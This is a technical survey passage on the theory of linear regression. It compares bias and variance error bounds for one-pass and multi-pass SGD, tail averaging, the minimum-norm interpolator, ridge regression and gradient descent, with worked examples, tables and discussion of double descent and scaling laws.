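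- For λ_i = 1/i², the drop is at most 3% of σ² when n = 1,000 and γ = 1/π². As Zhao and colleagues put it, SGD succeeds here by forgetting noisy labels, not by interpolating them.

Zou and colleagues also compared four methods on problems with d = 200 and σ² = 1: SGD with iterates averaged over the whole run, SGD with iterates averaged over the second half, ridge regression, and ordinary least squares, which becomes the minimum-norm interpolator when d > n. They combined two spectra, 1/i and 1/i², with three sets of true weights, w*_i = 1, 1/i and i^(−10), and averaged the results over 20 runs. Both versions of SGD did about as well as ridge regression and, in some of the six problems, much better than least squares. Averaging over the second half did better than averaging over the whole run.

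The authors chose the stepsize and ridge penalty that performed best in each case. Least squares has nothing to tune, so the comparison somewhat favours the other three methods, though not enough to explain a large gap. The inputs were Gaussian, so the experiments do not test the theorem's wider assumptions.

### Tail averaging

Averaging the whole run keeps the early weight vectors, which are still close to the starting point. This is why the head part of B falls only like 1/n² for a fixed direction. Tail averaging discards the first s weight vectors and averages the next n, so it uses about s + n examples. In the journal version of their paper (2023), Zou and colleagues show that B then becomes

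(1/(γn))² ∑_{i≤k*} (1 − γλ_i)^(2s) w*_i²/λ_i + ∑_{i>k*} (1 − γλ_i)^(2s) λ_i w*_i².

The new factor falls exponentially in s. If d is fixed and the smallest eigenvalue is positive, this part of the bias error disappears exponentially fast.

The variance error grows a little in return. Noise builds up over all s + n steps, but averaging smooths it over only n of them. With a second cut-off index k† = max{k : λ_k ≥ 1/(γ(s + n))}, the bracket in V becomes

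k*/n + γ ∑_{k*<i≤k†} λ_i + (s + n)γ² ∑_{i>k†} λ_i².

If s is proportional to n, this has the same order as before.

If the 1,000 training examples in the power-law example are split into s = 500 and n = 500, then k* = 7 and k† = 10, B falls from 0.0013 to 0.0004, and the bracket rises from 0.013 to 0.021. Ignoring G, the bound improves only if σ² is below about 0.06. Tail averaging is thus most useful when the starting point is far from w* relative to the noise. This is consistent with its better results in the simulations, because the stepsize there was tuned separately for each method.

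### The gap between the tail-averaging bounds

The upper and lower bounds for tail averaging do not match. In the upper bound, G contains ∑_{i≤k†} w*_i², the squared length of the signal in the head, without any factor that decreases with s. The lower bound does not contain this quantity. Zou and colleagues conjectured that the upper bound could be improved, and Meterez and colleagues reported in 2025 that the gap was still open.

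Zhao and colleagues found in November 2026 that both bounds were loose. During the first s steps, which they call the burn-in, random gradients turn the initial error in each direction into smaller errors in all the others. Those in the head shrink during the rest of the burn-in, which the old upper bound did not account for. Those in the tail hardly shrink and carry over into the average, but the old lower bound left them out.

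Up to constants, their new bounds contain the sum over all pairs of directions of

min(1/n, γλ_i)² · λ_j w*_j² · (1 − γ min(λ_i, λ_j))^(2(s−1)) · min(s, 1/(γ|λ_i − λ_j|)).

This is the error that starts in direction j and ends in direction i. The third factor shows that it decays at the rate of the slower direction. The last factor is the number of steps during which the transfer effectively takes place.

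A two-dimensional example shows how weak the old lower bound could be. The inputs are Gaussian with eigenvalues 1 and 1/(4γn), the labels have no noise, and the initial error is 1 in the first direction and 0 in the second. With s = n = 1,000 and γ = 1/6, Zhao and colleagues prove that the excess risk, defined with the factor ½, is at least 6 × 10⁻⁹. The old lower bound gives about 10⁻¹⁶⁵. Almost all of the remaining error is in the second direction, where there was none at the start. In this example the old upper bound has the right order, 1/(γn²).

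The new upper and lower bounds match only when feedback from the random gradients is limited. Random gradients turn excess risk into new error, which adds to the excess risk at later steps and so produces more error. Each round of this feedback must add less to the final error than the round before, by a fixed factor, so that the total stays within a constant multiple of the first round.

Zhao and colleagues prove the condition in two cases. For any spectrum, it holds if γ is at most 1/(2λ_1) and at most about 1/√(8α(s + n) tr(H²)). The second limit shrinks as the run gets longer. In the power-law example with 1,000 steps, it is about 0.006, a sixteenth of the stepsize used above. For power laws λ_i ≈ i^(−a) with a > 1, one fixed stepsize works for runs of every length. That stepsize is at most a quarter of the limit 1/(α tr H), reduced further by a constant that the paper does not compute.

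Some extra condition is necessary. Zhao and colleagues compare two one-dimensional input distributions with variance 1 that both satisfy the fourth-moment conditions with α = 3 and β = 1. One is the standard normal. The other takes the value 0 with probability ½ and ±√2 with probability ¼ each. Without label noise, each burn-in step multiplies the excess risk by 1 − 2γ + 3γ² for the first and 1 − 2γ + 2γ² for the second. With γ = 0.1, the two risks differ by a factor of about 180,000 after 1,000 steps. No formula that uses only the spectrum, w*, the stepsize, the run lengths, the noise variance, α and β can match both risks.

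The gap that Zou and co-authors left has closed for power-law spectra with a small enough stepsize. For an arbitrary spectrum with a stepsize that stays fixed as the run gets longer, the question of which further property of the inputs would determine the error is still open.

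## When variance error is the largest part of the total error

The excess-risk bounds for the minimum-norm interpolator and for one-pass SGD contain a variance term of order σ²D/n and a similar bias term. Whether the variance or the bias term is larger depends on the noise, the spectrum, the true weights and the strength of the regularisation. Some published results appear to conflict on this because they assume different signals. In one line of work the bias error vanishes faster than the variance error, and in another the variance error is negligible.

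### Equal eigenvalues and the peak near d = n

In *Two models of double descent for weak features*, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) prove that when all eigenvalues equal 1, the inputs are Gaussian and d ≥ n + 2, the interpolator's average bias error is exactly ‖w*‖²(1 − n/d) and its average variance error is exactly σ²n/(d − n − 1).

For d ≤ n − 2, ordinary least squares has no bias error and a variance error of σ²d/(n − d − 1). For d = n − 1, n and n + 1, the average error is infinite. In the table, n = 100 and σ² = ‖w*‖² = 1, so a model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 1. The last column gives the excess risk of ridge regression with the best penalty, calculated from the formula for large n and d.

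| d | Bias error | Variance error | Excess risk | Tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.41 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.62 |
| 110 | 0.09 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 1.01 | 1.51 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

The variance error is more than a hundred times the bias error at d = 110, and an eighth of the bias error at d = 1,000.

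The peak has a geometric explanation. With equal eigenvalues, the variance error is σ² tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹), and the i-th diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is one over the squared distance from the i-th training input to the span of the other n − 1 inputs. The directions perpendicular to that span form a space of d − n + 1 dimensions. With n = 100 and d = 1,000, the squared distance is about 901, so the model can fit the noise in one label with a small change to the weights. With d = 110, it is only about 11. With d = 100, only one perpendicular dimension is left, and the distance is sometimes so close to zero that the average of one over its square is infinite. When the distance is that small, the model needs very large weights to fit that label's noise.

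More data can therefore make predictions worse. With d = 110, raising n from 50 to 100 increases the excess risk from 1.4 to 11.2, because it brings n closer to the peak. Statisticians and physicists knew of the peak long before the term "double descent" became common. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) credits Opper and co-authors with early theoretical results and Duin with the first curves showing the peak on real data.

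The size of the variance-dominated region depends on the signal-to-noise ratio s = ‖w*‖²/σ². For large n, the bias and variance errors are equal at d ≈ 2.6n if s = 1, at 1.6n if s = 5 and at 1.1n if s = 100. Hastie and colleagues show that if s ≤ 1, the interpolator is worse than predicting zero at every d > n. If s > 1, it is better than predicting zero once d/n exceeds s/(s − 1), and its risk among overparameterised models is lowest at d/n = √s/(√s − 1). There the bias error is √s σ² and the variance error is (√s − 1)σ². Ridge regression with a tuned penalty has a lower risk than the interpolator at every d/n.

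The peak can occur with little label noise. Belkin and his co-authors also consider a model that uses only some of the features. The signal variance of the missing features then adds to σ² as extra noise. With 100 features, a total signal variance of 1, n = 40 and σ² = 0.04, a fit on 45 randomly chosen features has an average excess risk of about 6.5, of which label noise accounts for only 0.4. Most of the rest would remain with noiseless labels, so it counts as bias error here, although it grows near d = n for the same reason as variance error.

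Using all 100 features brings the excess risk down to 0.63, lower than any random selection of them achieves. This advantage comes from not knowing which features are useful. If the squared weights fall as 1/j² and features are added in order of importance, the excess risk is lowest with about 14 of them, at 0.08.

The formula for equal eigenvalues does not apply to every linear model. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) describes one whose error peaks at d < n. It also notes that, in many earlier studies, the error peaks because the fitted weight vector becomes very long near the interpolation point. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) derives exact formulas for noisy labels when the features are randomly chosen waves. Belkin and his co-authors had also found a peak in that design without noise.

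### SGD when the true weights have finite length

One-pass SGD has no peak at d = n, since its penalty of 1/(γn) is always present. Its variance error can still be the larger part. From their main theorem, Zou and colleagues derive a simpler bound for the stepsize γ = 1/(2α tr H), half the largest that the theorem allows. If the noise is independent of the inputs, it reads

excess risk ≤ 8α‖w*‖² tr(H)/n + 4σ²D/n.

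The first term comes from the signal and falls like 1/n for every spectrum. The second term falls more slowly whenever infinitely many eigenvalues are positive, because D then grows with n.

For Gaussian inputs with λ_i = i^(−2), ‖w*‖² = σ² = 1 and γ = 1/π², the bias term is 0.039 and the variance term is 0.052 at n = 1,000. At n = 1,000,000 they are 0.00004 and 0.0017, so the variance term is 43 times the bias term.

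The finite length of w* is what keeps the bias small. As for the interpolator, the bias error is at most of order λ̃‖w*‖², and for SGD λ̃ is 1/(γn). Leaving aside the error from random gradients, the variance error is therefore larger than the bias error, up to constants, whenever

σ²D > ‖w*‖²/γ.

This condition is sufficient for any signal of the given length. In the example, it holds from about n = 500 onwards. If σ² is 0.01 instead of 1, it holds only from about n = 5 million.

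For many signals, variance error becomes the largest part of the total error at a much smaller n than the general condition requires. With w*_i = 1/i and σ² = 0.01, the bias and variance errors are about equal at n = 10,000. The general condition allows for a signal placed exactly at the cut-off, where SGD does worst, but the weights 1/i put most of the signal in the first few directions.

For finite d and very large n, variance error makes up nearly all of the total error, because D stops growing once it reaches d and the bias error falls at least as fast as 1/n².

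### Scaling laws with no visible variance term

Researchers have found the opposite in work on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's test error from its number of parameters M and the amount of training data n. For large language models, they usually fit a constant plus two terms, one that falls as a power of M and one that falls as a power of n. Hoffmann and co-authors (2022) estimated the exponents at about 0.34 for M and 0.28 for n. Neither term grows with M, whereas a textbook variance error of σ²M/n would.

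Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, look for an explanation in a linear model. The inputs have infinitely many directions, with eigenvalues λ_i = i^(−a) for some a > 1. The model sees only M random combinations of them, so it has M parameters, and one-pass SGD trains it on n examples. For σ² = 1 and a constant initial stepsize, the test error is

σ² + M^(−(a−1)) + n^(−(a−1)/a),

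up to constant factors on the last two terms and logarithmic factors in n. The first of these terms is the signal that M combinations cannot express, and the second is the bias error of SGD. The variance error is of order

σ² min{M, (γn)^(1/a)}/n.

Variance error grows with the number of parameters M only until M reaches (γn)^(1/a), which is roughly SGD's cut-off index. Further parameters add directions that SGD barely trains, so they add almost no noise. This part of the explanation does not depend on the signal.

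Whether the variance error is small compared with the bias error depends on the true weights w*. Lin and his co-authors draw these weights at random with the same average size in every direction, so the signal variance ∑ λ_i w*_i² is finite but the length of w* is infinite. Such a signal has far more variance beyond the cut-off than one whose weights have finite length.

The next table uses infinitely many parameters and the same settings as before (a = 2, γ = 1/π², σ² = 1). The bias column leaves out the smaller contribution from random gradients, and the variance column is D/n.

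| True weights | n | Bias error | Variance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| w*_i = 1/i | 1,000 | 0.0013 | 0.013 |
| w*_i = 1/i | 1,000,000 | 0.00000004 | 0.00042 |
| w*_i = 1 | 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| w*_i = 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.0042 | 0.00042 |

The variance error is the same for both signals. As n grows, its ratio to the bias error rises from ten to about ten thousand for the first signal. For the second, the ratio stays at one tenth however large n becomes.

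That constant ratio is hard to square with the paper's statement that the variance error is of "strict higher order", meaning that it vanishes faster than the other errors. When M is large, the paper's own formula gives a variance error of

σ²(γn)^(1/a)/n = γσ² (γn)^(−(a−1)/a),

which is γσ² times the bias error. With a constant stepsize, both errors fall at the same rate. The formulas show that the variance error is never of larger order than the rest, so a fitted power law can absorb it. It is of strictly smaller order if the stepsize shrinks as n grows, or if n is much larger than M^a, when the limited number of parameters causes most of the error.

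The simulations are consistent with this reading. With γ = 0.1 and σ = 1, Lin and his co-authors fitted exponents for n of 0.34 when a = 1.5 and 0.49 when a = 2, close to the predicted 0.33 and 0.5. A variance term with the same exponent as the bias and a tenth of its size would not change the fitted exponents.

A short calculation extends the comparison to other spectra, still with equal true weights of size 1. At the cut-off λ_{k*} is about 1/(γn), so the head's variance error, σ²k*/n, is about γσ²k*λ_{k*}. The signal variance that SGD misses is the tail sum, about r_{k*}λ_{k*}, where r_k is the effective rank. The ratio of variance to bias is therefore about

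γσ² k*/r_{k*}.

For power laws, r_k is proportional to k, so the ratio stays constant. For eigenvalues 1/(i log^β(i+1)) with β > 1, r_k grows like k log k, so the ratio falls to zero and the variance error is of smaller order, as Lin et al. also prove. For λ_i = e^(−i), r_k stays near 1.6 while k* grows like ln n, so the variance error eventually becomes the larger error even though the signal has no preferred directions.

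### Signals between the two extremes

Lin and his co-authors also let the signal variance in direction i fall as i^(−b), which means that w*_i² is about i^(a−b). A larger b concentrates the signal in the first directions and makes the problem easier. Equal weights correspond to b = a, and w* has finite length only if b > a + 1. For 1 < b < a + 1 and large M, the paper proves that

bias error ≈ (γn)^(−(b−1)/a) and variance error ≈ σ²(γn)^(1/a)/n.

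With a constant stepsize, the variance error falls as n^(−(a−1)/a). It is of larger order than the bias error if b > a, of the same order if b = a, and of smaller order if b < a. The bound by Zou and his co-authors concerns signals of finite length, which are well inside the range where variance dominates. The scaling-law theorem concerns the boundary b = a.

Real data need not lie at that boundary, and the linear model does not determine where language models would lie. Lin and his co-authors argue that strong regularisation hides the variance error in practice. As evidence, they note that developers usually train these models for one or a few passes over the data, which tends to leave them underfitted, and that Muennighoff and co-authors, who used up to seven passes, needed a more complicated formula to describe their results. Both observations fit the explanation, but neither measures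 variance error directly.

The theory also suggests how to divide computation between the number of parameters M and the number of examples n. Each step of SGD takes computation proportional to M, so one pass takes computation proportional to M × n. When b = a, the best split, up to logarithms, has M growing as the 1/(a + 1) power of the total computation and n as the a/(a + 1) power. With a = 2, a thousand times more computation should be used for ten times more parameters and a hundred times more examples.

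### More than one pass over the data

One-pass SGD cannot take more steps than there are examples, but repeated passes remove that limit. If SGD takes t steps on examples drawn at random from the same n, its penalty is about 1/(γt) and keeps shrinking as training continues. The bias error falls, and the variance error rises because the model fits the noise in the n labels more and more closely.

Zou, Wu and colleagues, in *Risk Bounds of Multi-Pass SGD for Least Squares in the Interpolation Regime*, make this precise for problems in which an exact fit exists. The average excess risk of multi-pass SGD equals the excess risk of gradient descent with the same stepsize and number of steps, plus a fluctuation error that is never negative. The fluctuation error comes from the random choice of examples and shrinks with the stepsize. For λ_i = i^(−a) and random Gaussian weights of variance ω² in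 every direction, they bound the gradient-descent part by a constant times

ω²(γt)^(−(a−1)/a) + σ²(γt)^(1/a)/n.

The ratio of the variance term to the bias term is (σ²/ω²)(γt/n) for every a. With σ² = ω² and γ = 0.1, the variance term is a tenth of the bias term after one pass and equal to it after about ten. If γt reaches n^a, the variance term is of order σ², the same order as the interpolator's variance error for such a spectrum.

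A spectrum for which interpolation is benign can show the same reversal. For eigenvalues 1/(i log^β(i+1)) and ω² = σ² = 1, the bound for SGD that stops at a good time has a bias term of 1/log^(β−1) n and a smaller variance term of 1/log^β n. With an unlimited number of steps, the bias term stays the same but the variance term grows to 1/log n, which is larger than the bias term when β = 3. The excess risk vanishes in both cases, but for β = 3 training to the end slows the rate from 1/log² n to 1/log n.

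Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, return to the model with exponents a and b. With many parameters and t steps, the bias error is about (γt)^(−(b−1)/a) and the variance error is about σ²(γt)^(1/a)/n, up to logarithms. The two errors balance when γt is about n^(a/b). More than one pass over the data is worthwhile only if the signal is hard enough that a > b, in which case the extra passes improve the excess risk from n^(−(b−1)/a) to n^(−(b−1)/b).

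The following example uses a million samples, with a = 2, b = 1.5, σ² = 1, and the stepsize and all constants set to 1.

| Passes | Bias error | Variance error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.100 | 0.103 |

Before the balance point, a reused example helps about as much as a new one, to within a constant factor. After it, each further pass increases the variance error more than it reduces the bias error. In simulations with a = 2 and b = 1.5, the fitted exponents were close to the predicted 0.25 for one pass and 0.33 for several. If b lies between a and a + 1, extra passes do not improve the rate, because one pass with a suitable stepsize already reaches n^(−(b−1)/b).

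Changing the model is another way to learn a hard signal faster. In *Scaling Law for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Quadratically Parameterized Linear Regression*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write each weight as the square of a trainable parameter, which makes SGD move faster in directions where the weight is already large. For a > b, the excess risk after one pass is at most n^(−2(b−1)/(a+b)), up to logarithms. With a = 2 and b = 1.5, this is n^(−0.29), compared with n^(−0.25) for ordinary one-pass SGD and n^(−0.33) for multi-pass SGD.

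Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, ask how much fresh data K passes are worth. Their main theorem covers a fixed number of parameters d with all eigenvalues bounded away from zero. They take the last weight vector and choose the best constant stepsize for each K and n. The excess risk is then approximately

σ² tr(H) ln(Kn)/(4λ_d Kn) if K is much smaller than ln n, and

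σ²d/n if K is much larger.

Noise causes most of the error with both few and many passes. With few passes, the main source is the fluctuation of the last weight vector, which is not averaged with earlier ones. More passes allow a smaller stepsize, which reduces the fluctuation. The remaining error is σ²d/n, the variance error of ordinary least squares. More passes cannot remove it because it comes from noise in the labels.

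For inputs with equal eigenvalues, the theorem implies that unlimited repetition helps about as much as having (ln n)/4 times as much fresh data. The theorem assumes that K grows no faster than n^0.1, which overtakes ln n only at around 10¹⁵ examples, so its second case applies only to extremely large n. However, the paper's simulations with d = 100 show the same levelling-off at ordinary sizes. The result also depends on the constant stepsize. If the stepsize decreases during training, one pass already comes within a constant factor of σ²d/n for large n, and the benefit of repetition is at most of order λ_1/λ_d.

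Excess risk can also level off because of bias. Yan and his co-authors study noiseless data in which every input has a single nonzero coordinate, and coordinate i appears with a probability that falls as a power of i. The excess risk stops improving after enough passes over the training set. Without label noise, the remaining error is entirely bias. It comes from coordinates that never appear in the training set, so more passes cannot reduce it.

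They then trained a language model with 0.3 billion parameters on five datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, for 100 passes each, and compared the results with a single pass over 200 billion tokens. Repeated data helped nearly as much as new data for roughly the first five passes. The number of useful passes rose with the logarithm of the dataset size, with a correlation of 0.97. This agrees with the regression theory, but five datasets spanning a factor of ten in size are not enough to distinguish a logarithm from a small power. The experiment also does not separate bias from variance.

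### Comparing the two errors and choosing the stepsize

For every method in this section that has an implicit penalty λ̃, the variance error is the larger part, up to constants, when

σ²D/n > λ̃² ∑_{i≤k*} w*_i²/λ_i + ∑_{i>k*} λ_i w*_i².

For SGD, a smaller stepsize raises λ̃ and so moves error from the left side to the right.

The best stepsize does not make the two sides exactly equal. In the power-law model the variance error is proportional to (γn)^(1/a) and the bias error to (γn)^(−(b−1)/a). Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives

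variance error = (b − 1) × bias error.

With a well-chosen stepsize, the variance and bias errors therefore have the same order, so a variance error many times larger than the bias error usually means that the stepsize is too large. For example, when λ_i = i^(−2), w*_i = 1/i and σ² = 1, b is 4. With n = 1,000,000 and γ = 1/π², the excess risk is about 0.00042, nearly all of it variance error. The best stepsize is about 0.0017, some 58 times smaller. It gives a variance error of 0.000056 and a bias error of 0.000019, which reduces the excess risk almost sixfold.

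Tuning the stepsize γ cannot always make the bias and variance errors equal. With equal true weights and a = 2, they would be equal after one pass only at γ = 1/σ². For σ² = 1, that is about five times the theorem's limit on γ, so bias remains the larger error until further passes reduce it.

In the fixed-dimension setting of Yan et al., tuning the stepsize leaves the variance error larger than the bias error by a factor of order ln(Kn). The bias error of the last weight vector falls exponentially in γKn there, so a slightly larger stepsize removes most of the bias while adding little variance.

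The right side of the inequality can't be computed directly because the true weights are unknown in practice, but error on held-out data gives partial information. If this error falls when the stepsize is reduced and the number of steps stays the same, the variance error is above the level that minimizes total error. If it rises, the smaller stepsize has increased the bias error by more than it has reduced the variance error.

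## Interpolation, ridge regression, gradient descent and SGD compared

The error bounds for the different algorithms have nearly the same form and differ mainly in the effective regularisation λ̃, so a comparison starts with the size of λ̃ and how far tuning can change it. In the table, T is the tail sum ∑_{i>k*} λ_i, where k* is the algorithm's own cut-off index.

| Algorithm | Effective regularisation λ̃ | Lower limit on λ̃ |
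|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | T/n | T/n (nothing to tune) |
| Ridge regression, penalty λ ≥ 0 | λ + T/n | the interpolator's T/n |
| Gradient descent, t steps of size η | 1/(ηt) + T/n | the interpolator's T/n |
| One-pass SGD, stepsize γ | 1/(γn) | α tr(H)/n |

The gradient descent row comes from Wu and colleagues, who prove that stopping after t steps works much like a ridge penalty of 1/(ηt). The SGD row is for a constant stepsize. If the stepsize shrinks in stages, as in the version Wu and colleagues analyse, n/log n replaces n.

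Ridge regression and gradient descent can raise λ̃ as much as the user wants, through a larger penalty or earlier stopping. Because the tail is part of the training data, neither can lower λ̃ below the interpolator's value unless the ridge penalty is negative. SGD takes only n steps with a stepsize of at most 1/(α tr H), where α is 3 for Gaussian inputs, so its λ̃ stays above the interpolator's.

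The size of that gap depends on the spectrum. For the earlier spectrum, with ten eigenvalues of 0.1 and 100,000 of 0.00001, and n = 1,000, the interpolator has λ̃ = 0.001 and SGD cannot go below 0.006. For λ_i = i^(−2) and the same n, the interpolator has λ̃ of about 0.0000025, and the lower limit for SGD is 0.0049, about 2,000 times higher.

λ̃ determines the variance error up to constants, but it does not settle the bias error in the head. Ridge regression misses a share λ̃/(λ_i + λ̃) of the i-th weight. Gradient descent with λ̃ = 1/(ηt) would miss only about e^(−λ_i/λ̃) if the training data reproduced the covariance matrix exactly, and so does SGD if it keeps its last weight vector. For an eigenvalue ten times λ̃, ridge regression misses 9% of the weight and SGD misses 0.005%.

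### Why SGD copes with power-law spectra

For λ_i = i^(−2), the variance error vanishes as n grows for SGD but not for the interpolator, because their penalties differ. If the tail starts after k directions, the interpolator's penalty is about 1/(kn), which is as large as the eigenvalue 1/k² only once k reaches about n. SGD's penalty is 1/(γn) regardless of k, and it exceeds 1/k² once k passes about √(γn).

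In the earlier example with n = 1,000 and λ̃ = 0.0099, SGD had a variance error of about 0.007σ². Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.0099 has about the same error, and gradient descent stopped when 1/(ηt) = 0.0099 has about 0.010σ². All three methods can therefore keep the variance error small for this spectrum. This supports Zou and colleagues' remark that SGD with a constant stepsize performs comparably to ridge regression with a fixed penalty. Their penalty applies to the sum of squared errors, so it corresponds to a penalty of order 1/n here.

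### SGD against tuned ridge regression

Matching penalties is a crude comparison, because in practice people tune each method. *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies how many examples SGD needs to do as well as ridge regression with the best penalty. The analysis assumes Gaussian inputs and independent noise, and its version of SGD averages the weight vectors from the second half of the steps. It covers only problems on which ridge regression has an excess risk of at most σ².

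Let SNR be the signal-to-noise ratio ∑ λ_i w*_i²/σ², let n be the number of examples for ridge regression, and let

φ = tr(H)/(n λ_n),

with λ_d in place of λ_n if d < n. The factor φ is at least 1 and measures how far the first n eigenvalues are from flat. For every true weight vector, SGD with a suitable stepsize has an excess risk within a constant factor of that of ridge regression if it gets

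(1 + SNR) · φ · log(φ √(SNR · n)) · n

examples. If the signal-to-noise ratio is of constant order, d is at most a constant multiple of n and λ_i = i^(−a) with a ≤ 1, then φ is at most of order log n, and n log² n examples are enough. This is the class for which the paper states that SGD needs only logarithmically more data.

The conditions are restrictive. For λ_i = i^(−2) with at least n directions, φ is about 1.6n, so the formula requires more than n² examples. The class with a ≤ 1 also excludes benign overfitting by the interpolator, which needs d to grow faster than n.

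Each factor in the formula accounts for a limitation of SGD. Without label noise, unpenalized ridge regression recovers w* exactly once the examples span the space, whereas SGD still has some error after any finite number of steps. The factor φ reflects what a single pass can learn. Suppose n = 100 and there are two directions, with eigenvalues 1 and 1/10,000, and the signal lies in the second. Least squares has an average error of about 0.02σ². SGD with a stepsize of 1/3 moves the second weight only 0.3% of the way to its true value in 100 steps, and needs on the order of 10,000 examples to learn it.

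These are worst cases over the true weights w*. If w* points in a uniformly random direction, then for the class with a ≤ 1, SGD does as well as ridge regression with the same number of examples. The same holds more generally when the signal-to-noise ratio is of constant order and little of the signal lies outside the directions that SGD can learn in one pass.

In the other direction, Zou and colleagues prove that on some problems tuned ridge regression needs nearly n² examples to match SGD with n. Their proof puts the signal in the first direction and uses a tail of equal eigenvalues whose squares sum to a constant. Take n = 10,000 examples, one eigenvalue of 1, 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.01, w* = (1, 0, 0, ...) and σ² = 1. Ridge regression with total penalty λ̃ has a bias error of about λ̃² and a tail variance of about 1/(nλ̃²). The excess risk is lowest near λ̃ = 0.1, where it is about 0.017.

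SGD with a stepsize of 0.0005 has a larger penalty, 1/(γn) = 0.2, so it fits less of the noise. It still learns the first weight almost completely, because the share left to learn falls exponentially with the number of steps. Averaging the iterates from the second half of the run gives an excess risk of about 0.003. Ridge regression would need about 270,000 examples to match that risk.

The paper finds the same pattern for inputs with a single nonzero coordinate, which equals 1. For these inputs, SGD matches ridge regression without extra examples for any spectrum, while ridge regression can again need almost quadratically more examples than SGD. In simulations with d = 200, the sample size SGD needed to match tuned ridge regression grew almost in proportion to ridge regression's sample size when every true weight was 1, the least favourable of the three signals for SGD. When the weights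 fell as i^(−10), SGD needed far fewer examples.

### Gradient descent against ridge regression

Gradient descent can run for any number of steps, so it avoids the limit on steps that makes SGD need more data on some problems. Wu and colleagues prove that for every problem with a bounded signal-to-noise ratio, every n and every penalty λ ≥ 0, some stopping time gives gradient descent an excess risk of at most a constant times that of ridge regression. The constant depends on the signal-to-noise ratio and on the tails of the inputs. The theorem assumes that the whitened inputs have independent, sub-Gaussian components and that the average label is linear in the input.

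The natural stopping time is t = 1/(ηλ), because the error bound for gradient descent then has the same k*, λ̃ and D as the bound for ridge regression. When D is at most a fixed fraction of n, ridge regression has a matching lower bound, so the excess risk of gradient descent is at most a constant times that of ridge regression. Larger values of D need a separate argument because the bounds on the variance error no longer match. In that case ridge regression has an excess risk of at least a constant times σ², and gradient descent can match this up to a constant factor by taking no steps. It then predicts zero, and its excess risk is the signal variance, which is at most a constant times σ² by assumption.

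A simpler argument shows why the result is plausible. Gradient descent and ridge regression both multiply the least-squares solution along each eigenvector of the sample covariance by a factor between 0 and 1. If x is the sample eigenvalue divided by the penalty, then for small stepsizes this factor is 1 − e^(−x) for gradient descent and x/(1 + x) for ridge regression. The gradient descent factor is at most 1.30 times the ridge factor, so the variance error of gradient descent is at most 1.30² = 1.69 times as large. The fraction that gradient descent removes along each eigenvector, e^(−x), is never larger than the fraction that ridge regression removes, 1/(1 + x).

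This would finish the proof if prediction error could be added up along the same eigenvectors. It can when the test inputs are the training inputs, or when the true weights have the same expected size in every direction, the case in which Ali et al. obtained the constant 1.69 in 2019. In general, the sample covariance and the true covariance have different eigenvectors, so a smaller error along each sample eigenvector need not mean a smaller error on new inputs. Most of the proof deals with this mismatch.

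*Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) finds that gradient descent and ridge regression are similarly close on the training data. For a penalty λ that depends on the number of steps, the ridge-penalised training error of the gradient descent iterate at penalty λ/4 is no higher than the minimum at penalty λ. The argument extends to other losses that depend on the weights through Xw, such as those of generalised linear models, but comparing errors on new data needs further argument.

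Ridge regression can be much worse than gradient descent. In the example with one eigenvalue of 1 and 10,000 of 0.01, gradient descent with ηt = 4 has an excess risk of about 0.003, like SGD, while ridge regression with the best penalty has 0.017. When the true weights are equal, gradient descent and ridge regression do about equally well, because tuned ridge regression is then the best possible estimator for Gaussian data.

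### Gradient descent against SGD

Wu and colleagues call two methods incomparable if each can be worse than the other by more than any constant factor. Gradient descent and one-pass SGD are incomparable. Gradient descent wins when the signal lies in directions that one pass cannot reach, as in the example with two directions. The surprise was that SGD can also win, and Wu and colleagues constructed a problem that shows it. For any d ≥ n² it has

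λ_1 = n^(−0.9), λ_2 = ... = λ_d = 1/d, w* = (n^0.45, 0, ..., 0), σ² ≤ 1.

The signal variance is n^(−0.9) × n^0.9 = 1, and the tail sum is almost exactly 1. The excess risk of gradient descent is at least of order n^(−0.2), however many steps it takes. The excess risk of SGD with an initial stepsize of 1/(4 tr H) is at most of order (log n)/n.

The lower bound for gradient descent follows from the tail. The tail parts of the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, and they add a penalty of 1/n. The sample eigenvalue that belongs to the first direction is therefore about λ_1 + 1/n. Even if gradient descent fits that sample direction completely, the first weight is only

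λ_1/(λ_1 + 1/n) = 1/(1 + n^(−0.1))

of its true value. The missing share is about n^(−0.1), and since the signal variance is 1, the excess risk is about its square, n^(−0.2). Stopping earlier only increases the shrinkage. None of this involves label noise, so the bound also holds for σ² = 0 and for the minimum-norm interpolator, the limit of gradient descent.

SGD has a penalty of the same order here, 1/(γn), but it avoids the shrinkage because it never uses an example twice. Gradient descent reuses the same n examples, so while the first weight is still too small, the tail weights fit the missing part of each training label. The training errors and the gradient then go to zero before the first weight is correct.

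SGD also changes the tail weights to fit each example, but these changes barely affect the prediction for the next example, because its tail part is nearly perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The error on the next example therefore still reflects the full shortfall in the first weight, and the update reduces that shortfall.

A long, flat tail in the spectrum allows benign overfitting because the interpolator can use it to fit noise without spoiling new predictions. But the interpolator also uses the tail to fit part of the signal, and that part then contributes little to new predictions.

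The advantage requires SGD to return the last weight vector or an average of later ones. If it averages the weight vectors from the whole run, the head part of its bias error is of order (1/(γn))² w*_1²/λ_1, which is again n^(−0.2).

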